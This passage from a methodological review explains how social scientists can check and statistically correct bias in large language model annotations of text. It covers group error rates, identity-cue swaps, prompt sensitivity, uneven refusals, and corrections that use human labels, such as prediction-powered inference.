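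Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with patterns across many neurons. They tested commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, on hiring decisions with realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men by up to 12 percentage points. Their written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

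For each open model, the researchers averaged the activations for texts about two groups and took the difference, which gives a direction *u* in the space of activations. They then moved every new activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. In simplified form, with *u* scaled to length 1:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · *u* − midpoint) × *u*

This reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. The edit slightly lowered some models' performance on a general knowledge test, by up to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

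These two results are compatible because a direction combines small contributions from many neurons. An association can therefore be spread across the whole network and still be easy to remove once researchers know the direction. The edit gives good evidence that the model's internal signal for race or gender affected its decisions, but it doesn't show which training texts produced the signal, or whether pretraining or post-training linked it to hiring.

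Such a signal can also be present in a model without affecting its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27% of each group. But when the researchers added a strongly amplified version of the model's internal difference between the groups, they could turn nearly all of 32 sampled approvals for white-named applicants into rejections. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions for Black-named applicants were easier to change.

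Tripathy and Buckmann consider tests of outputs insufficient for this reason. But they multiplied the natural difference by up to 40, so the experiment shows only what the signal can do when amplified. Equal scores on the actual task matter more to a social scientist, though the signal is a reason to test again after changing the prompt.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break activations down into separate, recognisable concepts, but found no concept that clearly represented race. Information about race may be spread over many concepts, or the tools may have been too coarse.

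Negative results from simpler tools also need careful interpretation. A linear probe is a small classifier used to detect a characteristic, such as gender, in a model's activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows that a probe's success depends on the amount and quality of the test data as well as on the model, so a probe that finds nothing may just be too weak to detect the characteristic.

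None of these experiments examined scores for conversation. A direction that separates Black and white names might not capture dialect, which changed the scores much more than names did in Törnberg's audit. Researchers could test this in an open model by editing the direction and rescoring matched texts, but they can't edit a closed model this way because they have no access to its activations.

### Human coders are opaque too

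Nobody can inspect a human coder's neurons for the source of a warmth score either, but a project leader can ask the coder about a strange label, discover that the two of them understand "respect" differently, and retrain the coder. The project can also record who coded what and under which instructions. Outsiders lack that kind of record for Perspective.

Coders' explanations can also be wrong. In the Austrian experiment, people coded statements about immigration differently depending on a randomly assigned party label. A coder who attributed a negative code to the wording might have been sincere but unaware of the label's effect. Asking coders for reasons is a good way to find misunderstood instructions, but much less reliable for finding prejudices that they don't recognise or would rather not admit.

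Matched-text tests, which present the same statement under different party labels, are easier to run on models than on people. A person will probably remember the statement when it comes back with a different label, but a model in a new session won't. The test can show that the label changed the score even if nobody can explain how the model came to respond to the label.

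## What checks reveal bias and its amplification?

Researchers can check a set of scores for bias even if they can't trace the bias to its cause. The most common check is to compare some of the model's labels with human labels and report how often they agree. But overall agreement doesn't show whether the errors depend on who is speaking. A model can also get the total right while mislabelling a large share of the texts.

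### A correct total from wrong labels

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models label tweets for six qualities, including hate speech, offensive language and stance on abortion. The models are small (7 billion parameters each) and date from 2023 and 2024. Human labellers had marked 43.0% of the 500 tweets in the hate-speech task as hateful.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share of hateful tweets |
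|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its errors cancel out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. With the same error rates, its estimate would be 28% for a collection in which 10% of the tweets were hateful. A researcher comparing the two collections would find a gap of 15 percentage points instead of the true 33.

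Matching the total is also a bad way to choose a prompt. When Kotte asked Zephyr to reason briefly before answering, its misses fell to 20.2% of the hateful tweets, and the published figures imply that its false alarms also fell slightly, to about 22%. But its estimate of the total share of hateful tweets rose to 47.0%, which was less accurate than the estimate from the other prompt.

Kotte describes three patterns of error. A model with leniency bias avoids labeling content as harmful. Zephyr, for example, missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of harmless ones. Mistral and Qwen showed the opposite error, overcorrection, on hate speech. A model with neutrality bias plays down strong opinions. In the abortion task, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr estimated 27.9% and the other two models estimated 43.9%, because all three labeled too many tweets as having no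 stance. A study of polarization based on these labels would have made opinion look much milder than it was.

A model that shows one of these patterns on one task may not show it on another. Mistral and Qwen overcorrected on hate speech but missed more than a quarter of the offensive tweets. Kotte suspects that post-training causes the patterns, but the three models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this.

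Larger and newer models usually make fewer errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with trained coders on texts from 14 political science papers, and recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. Kotte's error rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. But an accurate model can still make more errors on some groups than on others. In September 2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on hate speech. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and harmless texts, but one still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups.

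### Seven checks and their blind spots

No single check covers every kind of bias, so a researcher comparing groups of speakers will usually need several.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by category and speaker group | Errors that are more common for one group | Prejudice that the human coders share |
| Regression of errors on speaker traits | Differences in error between otherwise similar speakers | Prejudice that the human coders share |
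| Swapping or masking identity cues | An effect of the cue on the score | Bias from cues that nobody changed |
| Giving people the same swapped texts | Amplification of the coders' bias | Bias that people and the model share equally |
| Repeating with other prompts and models | Findings that depend on one setup | Bias common to all the setups |
| Counting refusals by group | Uneven loss of data | Errors in the remaining labels |
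| Comparing scores with other measures | Scores that don't relate to other things as theory predicts | A constant penalty for one group |

### Error rates by group and the sample they need

For the first check, human coders label a random sample of each group's messages without seeing the model's labels. The researcher uses these reference labels to calculate the model's false positive and false negative rates for each group. Checking only the messages the model flagged takes less work, but it doesn't reveal the ones the model missed.

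Small samples often fail to reveal a difference between groups. Suppose the true false positive rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*. The number of harmless messages needed from each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the 5% and 15% rates from the earlier example of groups A and B, *n* is about 140. If each transcript is a single message and 20% of messages are hostile, the researcher must label about 175 transcripts from each group to find 140 harmless ones. The same formula works for false negatives, with hostile messages in place of harmless ones.

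| Difference to detect | Relevant messages per group | Transcripts per group if 20% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 5% and 15% | 140 harmless | 175 |
| False positive rates of 5% and 10% | 435 harmless | 545 |
| False negative rates of 20% and 30% | 295 hostile | 1,475 |

Checking for false negatives requires more transcripts because hostile messages are less common. A sample of 175 transcripts would contain only about 35 hostile ones. If the model missed 20% of group A's hostile messages, it would have to miss about 52% of group B's for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

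These numbers hold only if the messages are independent. Many messages may come from the same person, and a model that misreads someone's dialect once will probably do so again. With *m* messages per speaker and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same speaker's messages, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten messages per speaker and a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs about 270 harmless messages instead of 140.

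Kotte suggests labelling 50 to 100 texts before using a model on a whole dataset. That is more than enough to discover that a model flags 60% of harmless tweets. But if a researcher splits 100 texts evenly between two groups, a difference between rates of 5% and 15% will be statistically significant only about a third of the time.

Finding no significant difference between groups in a small sample is weak evidence of fairness, so researchers should also report the confidence interval. Even if the false positive rate were 7% in both groups, with 140 harmless messages from each, the 95% interval for the gap in rates would run from about −6 to 6 percentage points.

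When many groups are tested, some differences will look significant by chance. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and none of its 21 tests remained significant. Even so, on one of its datasets the model's error rate was 38% against Black evaluators' labels and 23% to 30% against those of other ethnic groups, a gap worth following up with more data. The paper compared groups of people who labelled the texts, but the same test works for groups of speakers.

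### Regressing the errors on speaker traits

For scores on a scale, a researcher can subtract the human score from the model's score and run the regression that Ashwin and colleagues used on the refugee interviews:

model's score − human score = *a* + *b* × (speaker in group B) + *c* × (other traits) + noise

Here *b* estimates how much more the model favours group B than the coders do. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a *b* of 0.2 points with 80% power takes about 390 passages from each group. With 15 passages from each, as in the Stanford check on gender, *b* would have to be about 1 point to be detected with the same power.

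The regression should include the same control variables as the study's main analysis. Adding others can hide bias that remains in the main analysis. For example, if the model marks down a dialect that most of group B speaks, controlling for dialect could bring *b* close to zero. But if the main analysis doesn't control for dialect, its comparison of the groups is still biased.

Random mistakes in the human scores only make *b* less precise, but a prejudice that coders share with the model cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Hiding names and party labels from the coders helps, but they will still see the dialect. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* warns that unreliable human labels are hard to identify with standard validation metrics, and it treats both the human and the model labels as noisy.

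### Swapping and masking identity cues

Two groups can have different error rates just because they say different things. An example comes from Wang and Song's tests with HateCheck, a set of short statements about seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But the set includes slurs that some groups have reclaimed, and these accounted for 8 of the model's 13 mistakes about Black people.

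To remove such differences, Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. For each group they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

GLM-5.3-Flash's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval that almost reached zero. The excess false negative rate for women persisted, at 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 Preview labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike.

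Human readers may make the same distinction, since "women like you" is a common phrase in personal quarrels. The study doesn't report human error rates for each group, so it can't show amplification. It also varies whom a statement is about rather than who says it, so the results don't directly apply to speakers.

A social scientist should run this kind of matched-text test with the transcripts and prompt from the actual study. Adding a control swap, such as replacing one typical white name with another, is also worthwhile. If this swap moves the scores as much as changing the apparent race does, the model may just be reacting to individual names.

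Masking names is a simpler check. The researcher replaces each name with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", rescores the conversations, and sees whether the gap between groups changes. Any change suggests that the names were affecting the scores. If the gap stays the same, dialect, topic or a mention of someone's church could still be affecting the scores. Masking dialect would require rewriting what people said, which could also change the meaning.

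### Giving people the same swapped texts

None of the checks so far measures amplification of human bias. To measure it, the researcher needs human coders to score both versions of the texts, and can then subtract the cue's effect on their scores from its effect on the model's scores. Each coder should see only one version of a text, chosen at random.

This experiment needs many human judgements. If coders give yes-or-no labels to 200 texts, with one person judging each version, the estimated effect of the cue on people could have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Even if the effect on the model were known exactly, the experiment would have 80% power only to detect amplification of about 14 points or more. Detecting amplification of 5 points with the same power could take nearly 1,600 human judgements of each version. More texts and more coders help, but having the same few coders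 judge more texts won't show whether other coders would react differently.

This cost probably explains why most audits of language models don't compare the model with human coders. A social scientist who only wants to compare groups accurately may not need that comparison, since a bias that distorts the result is a problem whether or not human coders share it. The comparison matters to someone deciding whether to replace human coders with a model.

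### Repeating the analysis with other prompts and models

The easiest version of this check is to run the same prompt several times and then try different wordings. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, offer software that paraphrases a prompt automatically and measures agreement between the resulting labels with Krippendorff's alpha:

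alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A low alpha suggests that the construct, the prompt or the text is too ambiguous. But Barrie and colleagues stress that a high alpha doesn't mean the labels are right.

Rerunning one prompt isn't enough to check for bias, because a model's labels can be stable across runs and still change with the task design. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, whether it had to state its confidence, and whether it labelled offensive language and hate speech together. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.91 between runs of the same design but 0.76 between designs. The estimated share of tweets containing hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations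 of model and design.

Much of that range came from the choice of model. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. The effect of a design also depended on the model. Showing six tweets at once raised the estimate for three models and lowered it for four, so a researcher can't apply a standard correction.

Human labellers are also sensitive to task design, but apparently less so than models. When Reiter and colleagues compared five ways of presenting the same tweets to people, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, roughly half that of the models' estimates. The comparison is rough because the human and model designs differed.

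A researcher studying group differences should recalculate the gap between the groups under every setup, because a prompt that barely changes the total could still reverse the gap. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed the direction of the difference for 68% of the real differences. The researcher should therefore choose the setups before seeing the results and report them all.

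Ordinary confidence intervals leave out this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the uncertainty in an average score into parts. In simplified form:

variance of the average = text variance / texts + prompt variance / prompts + model variance / models

Adding more texts reduces sampling error but not the variation due to the choice of model and prompt. Suppose the standard error from sampling is 1 point and the standard deviation across models and prompts is 3 points. A 95% interval based only on sampling error would then contain the average over all reasonable setups only 46% of the time. With four times as many texts, the interval would be half as wide and would contain that average 25% of the time.

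Messing found a milder version of this problem in real data. Three models each used five prompts to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. With 2,000 comparisons, ordinary 95% intervals from a single model and prompt contained the average of all 15 model-prompt combinations only 78% of the time. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

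For the safety labels, the choice of model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing reworded the instructions without changing the structure of the task, so this result doesn't contradict Reiter and colleagues. It suggests that adding a second model is often a better use of money than testing yet another rewording of the prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which choices matter for a particular task.

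Corrected intervals account for disagreement between setups, but not for a bias that all the setups share. In Kotte's abortion task, three models and four prompts produced 12 estimates of opposition, from 25.0% to 53.9%. The true figure, 67.5%, was higher than all of them.

Another way to vary the prompt is to change the definitions and check whether the model's labels change to match. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions between categories, so the definition of one kind of protest appeared under another's name. On American protest reports, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the label that fitted the new definitions 11% of the time and the original label 56% of the time. Training the model on human-labelled examples improved its ordinary accuracy but made it stick to the original labels even more.

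The swap is artificial, and a sensible human coder might assume the instructions contained a mistake. Still, it raises the possibility that a model asked to rate "respect" is using its own idea of respect rather than the researcher's. A less drastic test would narrow the definition, for instance by excluding stock polite phrases, and check whether scores fall for messages that contain only those phrases.

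### Counting refusals by group

Uneven refusals leave the true gap between groups uncertain. Suppose a model refuses to label 2% of group A's messages and 12% of group B's, and labels the rest correctly, with 20% of them hostile in each group. The true share of hostile messages could be anywhere from 19.6% to 21.6% in group A and from 17.6% to 29.6% in group B, depending on how many of the refused messages were hostile.

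This check requires no human labels for hostility, so the researcher can run it on the whole dataset. The main difficulty is recognising a refusal. A model may say it can't help, but it may also ask for clarification or start discussing the text. Haq and Saldías counted these evasions as "soft refusals". They searched the replies for typical phrases, then had people check a sample with equal numbers of apparent refusals and apparent answers. The checkers confirmed every apparent refusal.

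Researchers should also count texts that a content filter blocks and replies that their software can't read. Asking again until the model gives a number, as one study in the review by Desai and colleagues did, fills the gaps in the data but removes the evidence that one group's speech led to more of these failures. It is better to record the first refusal, then have a person label those texts.

### Comparing the scores with other measures

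If a score measures what it should, it should relate to other measures in predictable ways. In a study of deliberation, people whose messages score high for respect should also be rated as respectful by the other participants. The scores for the mathematics lessons that Hardy and Kim analysed failed a test of this kind, because teachers with higher scores tended to have pupils who learned less.

Desai and colleagues also describe discriminant validity, which means that a score doesn't just measure a related but different quality. A score for respect, for example, might be measuring formality. To check, a researcher could collect contemptuous messages in formal English and considerate ones in casual speech or dialect, and see whether the considerate messages score higher. This could reveal a bias towards formal style that a random sample of polite, formal speech would not.

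Passing such tests doesn't rule out bias against a group. If a model scores every speaker in group B half a point too low, the correlation between its scores and participants' ratings within each group won't change. The researcher can look for this bias by comparing the model's scores for speakers from the two groups who received the same rating from participants. But participants may be prejudiced too, and random error in their ratings can make the model's scores differ between groups in this comparison even when those scores are fair.

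Checking whether the scores show a predicted difference between groups is an especially weak test. If researchers expect one group to be more hostile because of a stereotype that the model has also learned, biased scores will appear to confirm their theory.

### What published studies check and report

Few published studies run nearly all of these checks. Desai and colleagues found 50 measurement tasks in leading journals. Researchers reported no validation for 8 of them and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42. For 39 tasks, they compared their results with an existing measurement, most often human labels.

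Some of these comparisons were weak. One used labels for only 50 of 68,000 posts. For six tasks, the researchers didn't report how well their human coders agreed. For eight tasks, they compared the model with an off-the-shelf text-analysis tool, but for six of those they hadn't checked that the tool worked on their data.

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 methodological papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models for annotation or gave advice about it. Of the 85 that recommended using the models, 48 disregarded validation.

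*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), by more than 70 researchers, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July. The 14 core items of the checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, include the exact model version, the full prompts, any human validation of the outputs, and how the researchers dealt with unusable replies. By October, at least one paper, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), had included the checklist as an appendix.

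*GUIDE-LLM* is a standard for disclosure, so researchers can complete it by stating that they did no human validation. Its item on whether the model behaves differently across groups, languages or contexts is optional. A 2026 task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research set out four criteria, which Reiter and colleagues summarise as measuring the intended construct, matching a benchmark, giving the same result when repeated, and holding up under other reasonable designs. None specifically requires comparing errors between groups of speakers.

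Desai and colleagues want journals to require authors to define the construct, disclose every part of the measurement procedure and document several kinds of validation. For a paper that compares groups of speakers, editors could also require a table of each group's error rates, with confidence intervals and the number of refusals.

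## Can a biased score be corrected with human labels?

Researchers can use human labels to help find a model's errors and remove them from a study's results. The model labels every transcript, and people label a random subset without seeing the model's answers. The researcher compares the two sets of labels in the subset to estimate the model's average error, then subtracts that estimate from the result for the whole collection.

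Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, two methods from 2023, use this idea to correct estimates such as a group's average or a regression coefficient. They don't show which transcripts the model got wrong outside the human-labeled subset.

### How the correction works

For linear regression, the same formula covers both methods, as Wang and Li (2026) show in *Beyond Hard Labels*. The researcher replaces the model's label for each transcript with

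corrected outcome = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Y is the human label, such as 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. The researcher has a prediction of this label, ĝ, for every transcript. R is 1 if people labelled the transcript and 0 if they didn't. π is the probability that the transcript is selected for human labelling.

If nobody labelled a transcript, R is 0 and the corrected outcome is ĝ. If people labelled it, the formula adds the prediction's error multiplied by 1/π. With a 5% chance of selection (π = 0.05), each labelled transcript represents 20 transcripts, so its error counts 20 times.

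The two methods differ mainly in how they choose ĝ. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference uses the language model's label as ĝ. Design-based supervised learning trains a small statistical model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the speaker's group. Wang and Li split the collection into five parts and predict the human labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that a transcript's human label doesn't influence its own prediction.

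The correction works because the researcher draws the human-labeled sample at random, with known probabilities. R/π averages 1 over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, so ĝ cancels out and the corrected outcome averages Y. This is true even if the language model is very inaccurate or biased, although a bad model makes the estimate less precise.

The guarantee fails if some transcripts have no chance of being selected for human labeling, for example when people check only the messages the model flagged as hostile. Researchers may select some kinds of transcript more often than others, as long as they record the selection probabilities. They can also include transcripts the model refused to label, by giving them any placeholder value for ĝ and sampling them like the rest.

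### Correcting group B's hostility score

In the earlier example of two equally hostile groups, 20% of group B's messages were hostile but the model reported 28%. Suppose group B has 10,000 transcripts of one message each, and people label a random 500. If this sample happens to match the collection exactly, it contains 100 hostile messages, of which the model misses 20, and 400 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flags 60. The model's average error is therefore

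(60 − 20) / 500 = 8 percentage points

The corrected figure is 28% − 8 points, or 20%.

The formula for individual transcripts gives the same answer. The model labeled 2,800 messages as hostile. Each of the 60 false alarms in the sample subtracts 20 and each of the 20 misses adds 20, so the total becomes 2,800 − 1,200 + 400 = 2,000, which is 20% of 10,000. If people had checked only flagged messages, the correction would have removed the false alarms without adding back the misses, giving 16%.

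A different random sample would give a slightly different correction. The errors are 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The standard error of the corrected figure is roughly

0.39 / √500 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

But the researcher could also have used the 500 human labels alone. Their standard deviation is 0.40, so the standard error is again about 1.8 points. The correction removed the bias, but the model's labels for the other 9,500 transcripts added almost no information.

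### When the model's labels add information

A more accurate model would make the estimate more precise. If a model missed 5% of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the standard deviation of its errors would be 0.22, and the standard error would fall to 1.0 point. Matching that precision without the model would take about 1,600 human labels.

Another way is to give the model's labels less weight:

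corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all transcripts − model's share in sample)

With λ = 0, this is the estimate from human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is the full correction. The term in brackets helps because a random sample may contain too many or too few hostile messages. If the model flags a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection, the sample probably has too many hostile messages, and the estimate should come down. But some of that difference is due to the model's mistakes, so an inaccurate model should get only partial weight.

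The best weight is approximately the covariance between the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model labels, which is 0.52 for group B. This weight reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 750 human labels instead of 500.

| Estimate from 500 human labels | Standard error with the original model | Standard error with the more accurate model |
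|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Full correction | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Correction with the best weight | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

A researcher comparing two groups must also let the correction differ between them. The model's errors average zero for group A and 8 points for group B, or 4 points overall if the groups are the same size. Subtracting 4 points from both would give 16% and 24%, which leaves the false gap of 8 points unchanged. In a linear regression with the score as the outcome, the correction is

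corrected coefficient = coefficient from model labels − coefficient from model errors

The second coefficient comes from regressing the model's errors on the same variables in the human-labelled sample. For the gap between A and B, this gives 8 − 8 = 0.

An older approach corrects the reported share using the model's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* contrasts it with prediction-powered inference. Rearranging the formula for measured prevalence gives

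true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

For group B, the corrected rate is (0.28 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 20%. But if the researcher had measured the error rates only in group A, the formula would have given 31% for group B, which is further from 20% than the uncorrected 28%.

The number of human labels a study needs depends on how precise its estimates must be. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts label 5% to 10% of a collection, but precision depends mainly on the number of labels, not the percentage. Labelling 5% of 10,000 transcripts gives 500 labels, while 5% of 1,000 gives only 50. With 50 labels, the standard error for group B after the full correction would be about 5.5 points.

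Software makes the calculations fairly easy. Fang and colleagues provide worked examples and compare several packages. Researchers should check what a package can correct, because some handle errors only in the outcome variable. The R package pspa also handles errors in explanatory variables, such as scores for teachers' warmth used to predict how much pupils learn.

### How well corrections work in practice

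The mathematical guarantees are most reliable with large samples, but researchers often have only a few hundred human labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested the two methods on four collections of English or German text with expert labels. The labels to be corrected came from DeepSeek v3, Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and BERT, a much older and smaller model. The team revealed some of the expert labels, estimated a regression, and compared the results with those from the full set of expert labels, repeating this 250 times for each setup.

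On average, both methods came closer to the full results than the revealed expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but it was less consistent. On a collection of news articles about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues couldn't find the reason, and agreement between the experts and the models didn't predict the problem. They also found both methods unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

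Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) got more favourable results in *Large Language Models*. They used descriptions of US Congress bills that trained people had already sorted by policy topic, and had four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, label the same bills. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts such as its sponsor's party.

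The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased for every model and prompt. The corrected estimates also had a smaller average squared error in every setup than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 human labels. But a bill's topic is usually much clearer than whether a remark is respectful, so the gains will probably be smaller when scoring conversation.

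Wang and Li used newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, along with Qwen3-32B. The models identified opinion in news sentences, hate speech in comments, and types of protest in event reports. The table gives the typical error in the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for the two tasks whose sample sizes are closest to that of the example with groups A and B. The ranges cover the three models, using only each model's most likely label.

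| Method | Hate speech, 300 comments labelled by people | Protest type, 450 reports labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Full correction | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
| Learned correction | 4.8–4.9 | 4.3–4.4 |
| No correction | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |

The full correction was no better than human labels alone, much as in the first calculation for group B. Learning ĝ from the human labels, as in design-based supervised learning, made the estimates more precise. So did using a model's probability for each category instead of only its most likely label. Doing both reduced the typical error by 8% to 21% compared with human labels alone, across all three tasks and models. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this is like having roughly 20% to 60% more human labels.

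For protest reports, in the last row of the table, all three models' uncorrected labels gave smaller typical errors than any of the corrected estimates. The labels' bias was apparently so small that estimating it from 450 reports added more error than it removed. But a researcher can't know that the bias is small without human labels, and a confidence interval that ignores the bias is unreliable. With learned correction, the 95% intervals contained the right answer about 93% to 95% of the time.

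### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

The largest comparison comes from Baumann and colleagues, whose 18 models often led to wrong conclusions when nobody corrected their labels. They tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. The approaches differed in three respects:

- how the researchers chose which texts people would label: at random, by the model's low confidence, or by a prediction of where the model would be wrong
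- whether they used human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a correction
- how they chose the model: at random, always GPT-4o, or whichever did best on the human-labelled texts

Simply mixing in human labels helped little. When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, the mixed labels still showed one 30% to 38% of the time. Replacing a few labels leaves most of the errors in place. If people relabelled 500 of group B's 10,000 messages and the researcher kept the model's labels for the rest, the reported share of hostile messages would fall only from 28% to 27.6%.

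Statistical corrections greatly reduced these false positives. One method, confidence-driven inference, cut them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed real differences more often than simply mixing the labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

In the example of groups A and B, with 10,000 transcripts per group and no correction, the gap between the groups has a standard error of 0.6 points. After a full correction with 500 human labels per group, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A study would then need a true gap of about 6 points for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with under 2 points if the smaller standard error could be trusted. The uncorrected study appears to have more statistical power because it treats the model's labels as true, and the same mistake produces a gap of 8 points that doesn't exist.

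Human labels alone did best on average. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. When researchers had only a few human labels, adding labels from a strong model sometimes helped. Choosing the best model for each task reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

This seems to contradict Ludwig and colleagues, who found that corrected estimates were always better than estimates from human labels alone. The choice of tasks may partly explain the difference, since Baumann and colleagues included difficult ones such as political ideology and the framing of issues. They also counted wrong conclusions about significance, while Ludwig and colleagues measured the size of the errors. A method can produce smaller errors on average and still lead to more wrong conclusions about significance.

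A researcher can use the study's own data to compare the standard error of the corrected estimate with that of the estimate from human labels alone. If the two are about the same, using the model has added work but little precision.

### What a valid correction requires

Ludwig and colleagues show that a regression using model labels without human labels is guaranteed to give the right answer to every possible question only if the model reproduces the trusted measurement on every text.

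With human labels, the requirements are much weaker. The researcher needs a way of measuring the construct that they would trust if time and money were unlimited, such as careful reading by an expert. People must apply that method to a random sample of the texts. The choice of texts to study must also be unrelated to which texts the model saw in training. Drawing the texts at random from a known collection, or using the whole collection, meets this last condition.

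If these conditions hold, the choice of model and prompt affects how precise the study's estimate is, but not what it estimates. This makes it harder to get a desired result by trying many prompts, but it is still possible because the corrected estimates vary by chance.

The human labels also have to be independent of the model's. Showing people the model's labels and asking them to fix the mistakes may not save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, describes an experiment with 350 annotators in which seeing a model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster. If group B's coders accepted half of the model's false alarms and half of its misses, the measured error would be 4 points instead of 8, and the "corrected" figure would be 24%.

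### When the human labels are biased

The hardest objection to all these methods is that they move the results towards the human labels, which may themselves be biased. Suppose the coders misread group B's dialect and label 26% of its messages as hostile, when the true share is 20%. The model's error measured against those labels is then only 2 points, and the corrected figure is 26%. Collecting more labels from the same coders would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If the model had reported 22%, the correction would have moved the result further from the true share.

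So, on average, correction removes any amplification of these coders' bias from the estimate but leaves the bias itself. This is a realistic concern for conversation research, since annotators were more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they weren't told about the dialect.

For a construct like respect, it may be unclear whose labels should count as right. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) studied body-camera footage from the Los Angeles police. They had 27 annotators rate how respectful officers and drivers were on a scale from 1 to 5, mainly from transcripts. Five had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or incarcerated, and the other 20 were residents with neither background.

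| Annotators compared with other residents | Rating of officers | Rating of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in law enforcement | +0.53 | +0.84 |
| Arrested or incarcerated | +0.55 | +0.17 (not significant) |

Both groups gave officers higher respect ratings than the other residents did, which one might not expect of people who had been arrested. The annotators' age, gender and race made no significant difference. The smaller groups had only five and two people, so these results provide little evidence about former officers or formerly incarcerated people in general. The two people who had been arrested may just be generous raters. But the results show that the choice of annotators can change a respect score by half a point.

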